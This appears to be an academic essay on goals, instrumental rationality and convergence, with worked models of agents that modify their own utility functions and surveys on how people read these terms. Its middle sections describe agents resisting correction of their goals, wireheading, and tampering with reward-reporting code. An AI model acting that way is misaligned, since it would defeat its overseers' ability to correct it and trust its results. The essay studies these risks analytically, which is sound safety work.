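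The exception also rests on a reason that would excuse too much. Suppose a father wants his children to inherit his house, knows that this requires signing a will, and never signs one. By the time the house goes to somebody else, he is dead and has no goals, so he never fails to achieve a goal while he still has it. Yet he seems plainly instrumentally irrational. Southan and colleagues could say that their exception doesn't cover him, because the means he neglects is a signature, not a goal. But the reason they give for the exception applies to him just as well as to Marian.

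Marian would have a better defence if she gave up the goal on the spot. If she stops wanting a blue wall at the moment she declines to press, she never has the goal while refusing the means, so the timing argument succeeds. People often change their minds this way. Some critics object that every deliberate act begins before it takes effect, so an agent that drops a goal on purpose must decide to do so while it still has the goal. This is doubtful for a person, since deciding to give up a plan may simply *be* giving it up. But a machine that changes its goal by editing its own code chooses the edit while it still has the old goal, which puts it in Marian's position on the first day.

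### Which utility function judges the future

An expected-utility maximiser adds up the utility of later outcomes, but if its utility function can change, someone has to specify which function to use. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study this with a model in which each action specifies both what the agent does in the world and which utility function it will have next. The agent can adopt any available function at any step, and it knows which actions change its utility function.

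Let u<sub>1</sub> be the function the agent starts with. If it judges the whole future by today's function, it maximises

$$V_{\text{today}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-1}\,u_1(h_k)\right]$$

If it judges each step by whichever function it will have by then, it maximises

$$V_{\text{then}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-1}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

Here h<sub>k</sub> is everything that has happened in the world up to and including step k, and u<sub>k+1</sub> is the function the agent has after acting at step k. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Everitt and colleagues sum over infinitely many steps, but two are enough to show the difference.

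Suppose a robot has two days to paint a wall blue. Its original function scores each day from 0 to 1 by how much the robot paints, and weights both days equally. The robot can score 0.6 on the first day, when it has to put up a ladder, and 0.8 on the second. On the first day it can also replace its function with one that scores every situation 1. It would still paint as usual that day, but on the second day painting and idling would score the same, and we assume it would idle.

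If the robot uses today's function and foresees that it would idle after replacing it, keeping the function is worth 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and replacing it is worth 0.6 + 0 = 0.6, so the robot keeps it. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent "realistic".

A "hedonistic" robot scores each day with the function it will have on that day. Keeping the original function on both days is still worth 1.4, but replacing it is worth 1 + 1 = 2, because the robot then scores both days with the new function. So it replaces the original function and leaves the wall unfinished.

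An "ignorant" robot uses its current function but assumes that it will keep painting however it modifies itself. It values both options at 1.4, so it may choose either. If it replaces its function, it will paint only 0.6, not the 1.4 it expected.

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always gives the top score is optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself. A realistic agent may change itself, but in any situation it actually reaches, its new policy will do as well by the original utility function as the old one would have. Hibbard had proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

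A realistic agent can change its goal when it expects to act the same way afterward. Suppose a machine wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and is certain that killing will never get it more paperclips. It expects to lose nothing by dropping the condition about killing, since it would act the same way without it. But if it is wrong, and killing would get it more paperclips, it might kill people once it has dropped the condition.

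The theorem doesn't rule out other ways of cheating. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess player that receives rewards through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1. A realistic player won't use the bug, because its future self would have no reason to play well. But it might keep its utility function and alter the program that reports who won, which would give it high rewards for games it had lost.

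Whether an agent has reason to keep its goal also depends on how far ahead it looks. A machine that counts only the paperclips it makes in the next minute has no reason to avoid an action that makes ten paperclips in that minute and then changes its goal to baking. If it also counts the minute after that, it has a reason to prefer an action that makes ten paperclips and leaves its goal unchanged.

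### Breaking no rule and doing best

Some critics have taken Southan and colleagues to be describing short-sighted or hedonistic agents. Southan denies both, and another of their examples shows why. Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she drops the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. Declining is a failure by the goal she had on Monday. By Southan and colleagues' standard, it is neither a failure nor a success, because she no longer has that goal on Tuesday. A hedonistic agent drops its goal to get a higher score, whereas Ronya gains nothing by dropping hers and merely breaks no rule.

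The two sides therefore apply different kinds of standard. Means-end coherence forbids certain combinations of attitudes and permits everything else. Ronya may keep the cake goal and eat cake, or drop the goal and decline. Expected-utility maximisation ranks all the options, so if she ranks them by Monday's goal, she must prefer keeping that goal. If she doesn't care whether Monday's goal succeeds after she has dropped it, neither option is better.

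To predict what an agent will do, we need to know how it ranks possible futures. Knowing that it could drop its goal without being irrational isn't enough. A capable machine that ranks futures by its present utility function will normally keep that function, whether or not dropping it would be irrational. For AI safety, this is the result that matters, and it is worrying. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers want its function to change as it learns what people value, the agent may prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning.

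### What having a goal involves

Much of this dispute is about what a goal is. Southan defines it as an end that an agent intends to bring about. An intention can lapse, and someone who abandons a plan to run a marathon doesn't normally owe it to her earlier self to run. Many of the critics mean something closer to a utility function, which governs all of an agent's choices, including whether to keep that function. They find it hard to see how an agent that cared about an outcome could knowingly stop caring and get nothing in return. If it did so calmly, they would doubt that it had ever had the goal.

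*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats goals as representations that control behaviour through a principle of rationality. For example, a runner's goal of finishing the Boston marathon helps explain why she trains. The account is compatible with both sides because it leaves open whether the goal also controls her decisions about the goal itself.

Designers can also build agents to keep their goals. In the language described in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, an agent by default keeps a goal after an action unless it believes it has achieved that goal. Such an agent keeps its goals because of how the language works, without calculating that keeping them is useful. Southan makes the same point about any machine that can't revise its goal. That it keeps its goal is no evidence for instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what agents do for the sake of their goals.

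When people want something for its own sake, the desire may or may not be worth protecting. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *to what degree do we have goals* says he would refuse to press a button that removed his desire for peace on earth, because he wants peace. But if he "wanted" heroin, he would press a button that removed the desire and consider the problem solved. He wants there to be peace even if he stops wanting it. The craving would give him a reason to get heroin only as long as it lasted. If Ronya's goal is like the craving, she loses nothing by dropping it. But if she wants to eat the cake on Tuesday even if she no longer wants to by then, dropping the goal defeats it.

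The theorem about realistic agents covers only goals that resemble the desire for peace, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the utility function ignores any changes the agent makes to itself. For such goals, there is little to dispute. They call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function, since that is what it maximises. It remains an empirical question whether the systems people build will have such goals, plan far enough ahead and foresee what a change would do to them. A trained policy that has only learned to buy the cheapest ticket does not compare possible futures, so it has no reason to protect that habit or give it up.

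Designers who want a machine to accept correction might try to give it goals that resemble the craving, so that it loses nothing when they change them. The painting robot shows that this is hard to get right. Suppose the designers add a rule that gives the robot a fixed score for the second day if it no longer has its painting goal. If that score is 0, giving up the goal is worth 0.6 and keeping it is worth 1.4, so the robot resists the change. If the score is 1, giving up the goal is worth 1.6, so the robot has a reason to get rid of it unprompted. The robot is indifferent only if the score is exactly 0.8, the amount it would have earned by painting that day. If rain were going to halve the second day's work, the score would need to be 0.4, and a robot that still received 0.8 would do better by giving up its goal.

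## Why the term confuses people outside the field

People disagreed about whether a rational agent keeps its goals partly because they used "goal" in two ways, to mean either an intention that can lapse or a utility function that governs all of an agent's choices. They could look up each other's definitions, but someone who reads in a newspaper that "the system is instrumentally rational" has only the everyday meanings of the words to rely on.

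If the sentence is about the booking program, a decision theorist, a philosopher of action, a critical theorist in Horkheimer's tradition and a newspaper reader would each interpret it differently and reject it for different reasons.

| Reader | What the sentence means to them | What would make them reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theorist | The program picks the ticket with the best expected outcome, given its own estimates and preferences | It books the flight although the train scores higher on its own figures |
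| Philosopher of action | The program's intentions fit together | It intends a 9:00 arrival and believes that this requires intending to book the train now, but has no such intention |
| Critical theorist | The program and the company behind it look for efficient means and never examine the ends | The people who run it regularly ask whether its targets are worth pursuing |
| Newspaper reader | The program is sensible, or coldly logical, or a useful tool | The user misses her meeting, however good the bet was |

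The decision theorist could accept the sentence as a technical description, and the critical theorist could accept it as a complaint. If the newspaper reader then defends the program against the complaint, the reader and the critical theorist may not disagree about anything the program does.

### "Rational" as praise or as coldness

Some readers are reassured by the sentence "A superintelligent AI would be perfectly rational", because they assume a rational person wouldn't turn the planet into paperclips. Others imagine someone cold and selfish. A plainer wording is "It would be very good at achieving whatever goals it had", which leaves open whether those goals are worthwhile and who would benefit.

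Both reactions fit the way people ordinarily use the word. *Folk standards of sound judgment* (Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues, 2020) compared what people mean by "rational" and by "reasonable". In one study, 239 online workers listed three characteristics of people who behave rationally and three of people who behave reasonably. Thoughtfulness, calm and intelligence were common in both lists, but the workers more often described rational people as logical, analytical and unemotional, and reasonable people as honest, kind and fair. They also thought society sees rational people as more selfish. In another study, 241 people expected a rational person to search all the alternatives for the best one, and a reasonable person to accept one that was good enough.

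The researchers found a similar difference in more than 5 billion words of online news. They listed the 100 nouns that most often followed "rational" and the 100 that most often followed "reasonable". On the "rational" list, 33% of the nouns were abstract or about the individual, compared with 6% on the "reasonable" list. Nouns that involve other people or changing circumstances, such as "precaution", made up 40% of the "reasonable" list and 4% of the "rational" one.

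They also tested what people expect in the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of $10 to share with a stranger, who has to accept. Participants expected a reasonable person to share 7% to 20% more than a rational one, depending on the experiment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In that game, 303 of 387 responses predicted that a reasonable person would cooperate, while predictions about a rational person split almost evenly, 190 to 197.

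The words had a smaller effect on people's own behavior. In a study of 1,116 people, those who had just recalled acting reasonably offered an average of $4.28 in the Dictator Game, and those who had recalled acting rationally offered $3.96. In Pakistan, the difference in expectations was also clear among street merchants and villagers who live mainly by barter, but among bank employees it was small enough to be due to chance.

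Ordinary usage and decision theory both associate rationality with looking for the best option, but ordinary usage also associates it with selfishness. In decision theory, a player who has $10 to share with a stranger and cares only about the stranger's welfare is rational to give it all away. A reader who doesn't know this will hear "the AI is rational" as a claim about whose interests the AI serves.

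Grossmann and colleagues also found that people tended to prefer a rational agent to act for them and a reasonable one to act for the other side. They asked about human agents, but the same preference would make sense for the booking program. The user wants the best ticket, while her colleague in Berlin would prefer a program that doesn't lie to him about full flights.

### "Instrumental" as a word for tools

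"Instrumental" describes how a step relates to an aim, but because an instrument is a tool, "the AI's rationality is instrumental" can sound as if the AI were a tool with no aims of its own. A burglar who brings a crowbar is being instrumentally rational, though he is not anyone's tool. One could instead say that "the AI takes steps that help it towards something else" or, for a particular instrumental goal, that "the program is after the ticket only because the ticket gets the user to Berlin".

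Calling AI a tool may affect people's beliefs less than one would expect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch either no video or a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far these models have 40 mental capacities. The average rating was 2.76 among those who saw the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. The tool video had no such effect, though its viewers were more confident than people who saw no video that they could get a model to do what they wanted. A later study with 604 people again found that the companion video raised the ratings.

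One reason may be that participants already had little belief for the tool video to reduce. On average, they rated the group of capacities that included having intentions at only 1.75. Chen and colleagues didn't test the word "instrumental", but their results suggest that it is more likely to confirm what many readers already assume than to change their minds.

### Four things that "goal" can mean

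"The AI pursued its goal" could refer to at least four things in the case of the booking program. A writer can avoid the ambiguity by naming the one they mean:

- **The designer's aim.** "The company built it to win repeat customers."
- **The training objective.** "Training rewarded it for punctual arrivals and penalised it for high fares."
- **The user's request.** "She asked it to get her to Berlin by 9:00."
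- **What the system learned to pursue.** "It has learned to buy the cheapest ticket."

All four sentences can be true of the same program. If the program then buys a cheap ticket for a train that always runs late, it has done what it learned to do but not what the user asked, so it would be accurate to say either "the AI abandoned its goal" or "the AI stuck to its goal."

Saying that an AI has "its own goals" is similarly ambiguous. According to *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), people still specify most of the end goals of current AI agents, and the systems work out the sub-goals. For example, a passenger gives a driverless car a destination, and the car plans the route. Someone who says that the car has its own goals may mean only that it chose the route, but a listener may think it can choose the destination.

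This difference may matter less to the public than it does to AI safety researchers. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one, the user tells it to make money by hacking. In another, the user tells it only to make money, and it chooses hacking. In the last, it decides for itself to seek power, and hacks the accounts to get money for that purpose. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100:

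| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 73 | 49 |

Blame shifted to the AI once it chose the means. Ratings of how far the AI had caused the harm followed the same pattern and did not differ significantly between the two versions in which it chose to hack. So it made little difference whether the AI had also chosen the end. Participants may still have understood the distinction but thought hacking a bank was bad enough either way. With just over 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small effect.

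### What people mean when they say an AI wants something

General readers are now more likely to associate AI with chatbots than with robots. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults, 29% said chatbots were the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, while 8% named robots or science fiction.

It is harder to find out how many people think chatbots have aims. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a September 2025 poll in which 37% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said it doesn't, and 16% weren't sure. Verasight attributes these views to "Americans" in a survey of 1,519 adults, but only 353 people answered the question. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* gives the same base of 353 for another question from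 that survey, which suggests that the 353 were people who use AI for their mental health. They may well be more likely than others to think it has intentions.

A "yes" in such a poll is also ambiguous, because people often talk about machines as if they had aims. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes people who had configured their own AI companions. One said she knew AI had no consciousness, but hers felt like a being with a soul. Another example is a companion that searched a school's website after a scheduled wake-up. The user could explain what had triggered the search but still saw the choice of what to look for as the companion's own.

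Others seem to mean it literally. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points to cases in which people took extreme actions after becoming closely attached to a language model. Someone can believe that a model can plan without holding this kind of view. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish attributing intelligence, which includes reasoning and planning, from attributing emotions or consciousness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that current systems' abilities support "as-if" talk of goals, but treats whether a system generates goals independently as a further question.

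Some readers will take "The chatbot wants you to keep talking" as shorthand, and others will take it as a report of a desire. If the writer means that the company trained the chatbot on a measure of how long people stay, it is better to write that.

Blaming an AI system can harm people. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. At first, 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to reassign the fault. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. This gives some support to Timaite and Castelle's suspicion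 that talk of AI "agents" is convenient for companies. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary how the cases described the AI, so they can't show that talk of its goals or agency caused the jurors to blame it.

### Instrumental rationality, goals and convergence

The sentence "The AI is instrumentally rational, so it will seek power" confuses three ideas: instrumental goals, instrumental rationality and instrumental convergence. A program that books trips pursues a ticket as an instrumental goal, a step toward the trip. Calling the program instrumentally rational means only that it is good at choosing such steps. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that agents with different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals. For instance, a program that books trips and one that orders groceries both need a working payment card, so both might try to replace an expired card.

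The prediction doesn't follow from the definitions because, as Gallow argued, an agent may decline something useful if getting it means giving up too much. A more careful sentence would be "Many different aims would give a capable AI a reason to seek power, if it could do so without giving up too much."

*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (Morris, 2025) shows how easily the ideas and the traditions behind them can merge. It proposes that people negotiate with very advanced AI because they won't be able to control it. Morris describes instrumental rationality as an optimisation process found in all intelligent agents, defines it as acting to best achieve one's goals with the information and resources available, and cites both Bostrom and Weber.

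The definition fits Bostrom much better than Weber. For Weber, an intelligent person who acts out of habit or rage isn't being instrumentally rational. An instrumentally rational person also weighs her ends against one another, which Bostrom's definition leaves out. Morris also cites Simon for the claim that intelligence implies instrumental rationality by definition, although Simon is known for arguing that agents with limited time settle for a good enough option.

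The difference matters when Morris claims that a superintelligence can't be both instrumentally rational and indifferent to a valid reason for negotiating. This may be true if being rational includes responding to good reasons of every kind. But in Bostrom's sense, a machine has a reason to negotiate only if doing so serves its final goal, such as making paperclips. Morris can answer that people should offer such a machine something it needs, and the paper recommends finding goals that depend on one another. The proposal then works only if people have something to offer, which logic can't guarantee.

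Morris moves from instrumental rationality to instrumental goals and then to convergent ones within a few sentences, and concludes that goals such as staying in existence inevitably emerge. Morris also calls continued existence, autonomy and knowledge "prerequisites" of intelligence. But an agent can need something without pursuing it, as a chess program needs electricity but does nothing to secure it. Instrumental convergence is about what agents *do* to achieve their goals, so a list of what they need to exist doesn't establish it. Morris is more careful about power, saying that it becomes a common goal only under particular pressures.

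### How well AI experts know the terms

Many people who work on AI are also unfamiliar with this vocabulary. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated their knowledge of several concepts on a five-step scale: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, know it well.

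Field's abstract overstates how unfamiliar the term "instrumental convergence" is. It says that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but according to the body of the paper, 21% is the share who chose the top two steps of the familiarity scale. About 16% more knew a little about the concept, so at least 37% had heard of it. The other 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, and because the table combines these two groups, it doesn't show how many had never heard of it.

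Even the correct figures are weak evidence about the public. The respondents had training or experience in machine learning, and they may have been unusually interested in AI safety, since nine in ten of the people Field contacted didn't reply. Field also asked people only to rate their own knowledge, so someone who thought instrumental convergence was another name for instrumental rationality could have claimed to know it well.

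Respondents who were less familiar with the concept tended to be less worried. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, compared with 41% of the rest. Less familiar respondents also tended to agree more that people overstate catastrophic risks, but this relationship was weak. The correlation between familiarity and agreement was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

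Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The correlation between knowing the terms and being worried can't establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. A third factor, such as working in AI safety, could also produce both. About one respondent in ten was an AI safety researcher, and Field recruited most of them through a safety fellowship. These researchers are likely to know the terms and to be worried, which could create much of the correlation even if reading about the concept changed nobody's mind.

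The survey included a better test of cause and effect. Field asked respondents for their views before and after they read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. The passages had no clear effect, but they were short and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

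People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs.

### Whether better definitions would settle the disputes

If people disagree about AI because they use words differently, agreeing on definitions should resolve the disagreement. One way to check is to restate their positions without the disputed word and see whether they still conflict.

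Disagreements about whether an AI system can have goals of its own are sometimes smaller than they appear. Popa and Dung seem to disagree about this, but both can be right. If we restate their views without the word "goal", Popa's is mainly about how to judge the booking program's failures, and Dung's helps to predict what the program will do next.

In other cases, people accept the same definitions and still disagree. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a belief as a system's picture of how things stand, and a desire as its picture of a state to bring about, or a ranking of several such states. It concludes that there are good reasons to see many AI systems as agents that have both. A critic can accept the definitions but reply that this is only a useful way of talking about mechanical devices. The paper answers that if we can't explain a system's behaviour well without ascribing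 agency to it, that is good evidence that the agency is real. The remaining disagreement is about what an explanation has to do before we should believe in the things it mentions.

Field's respondents also disagreed about statements that contain no technical terms. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the AI safety researchers gave "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" an average of 1.29, and the academics gave it 2.93. A definition of instrumental convergence might help the academics understand why the safety researchers disagree with the statement, but they couldn't learn from it whether a capable system would resist being shut down. That depends on what training produces and on what the system would lose by resisting.

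Definitions are even less likely to settle disputes about values. Many people think an AI system should be aligned with the aims of whoever uses it. Chai and Railton object that users can be malicious, and would instead align AI agents with core ethical principles and principles of sound reasoning. Both sides can agree on what "goal", "rational" and "aligned" mean and still disagree about what kind of system to build, because Chai and Railton's side is more afraid of dishonest users, while their opponents are more afraid of machines that overrule users who are honest.
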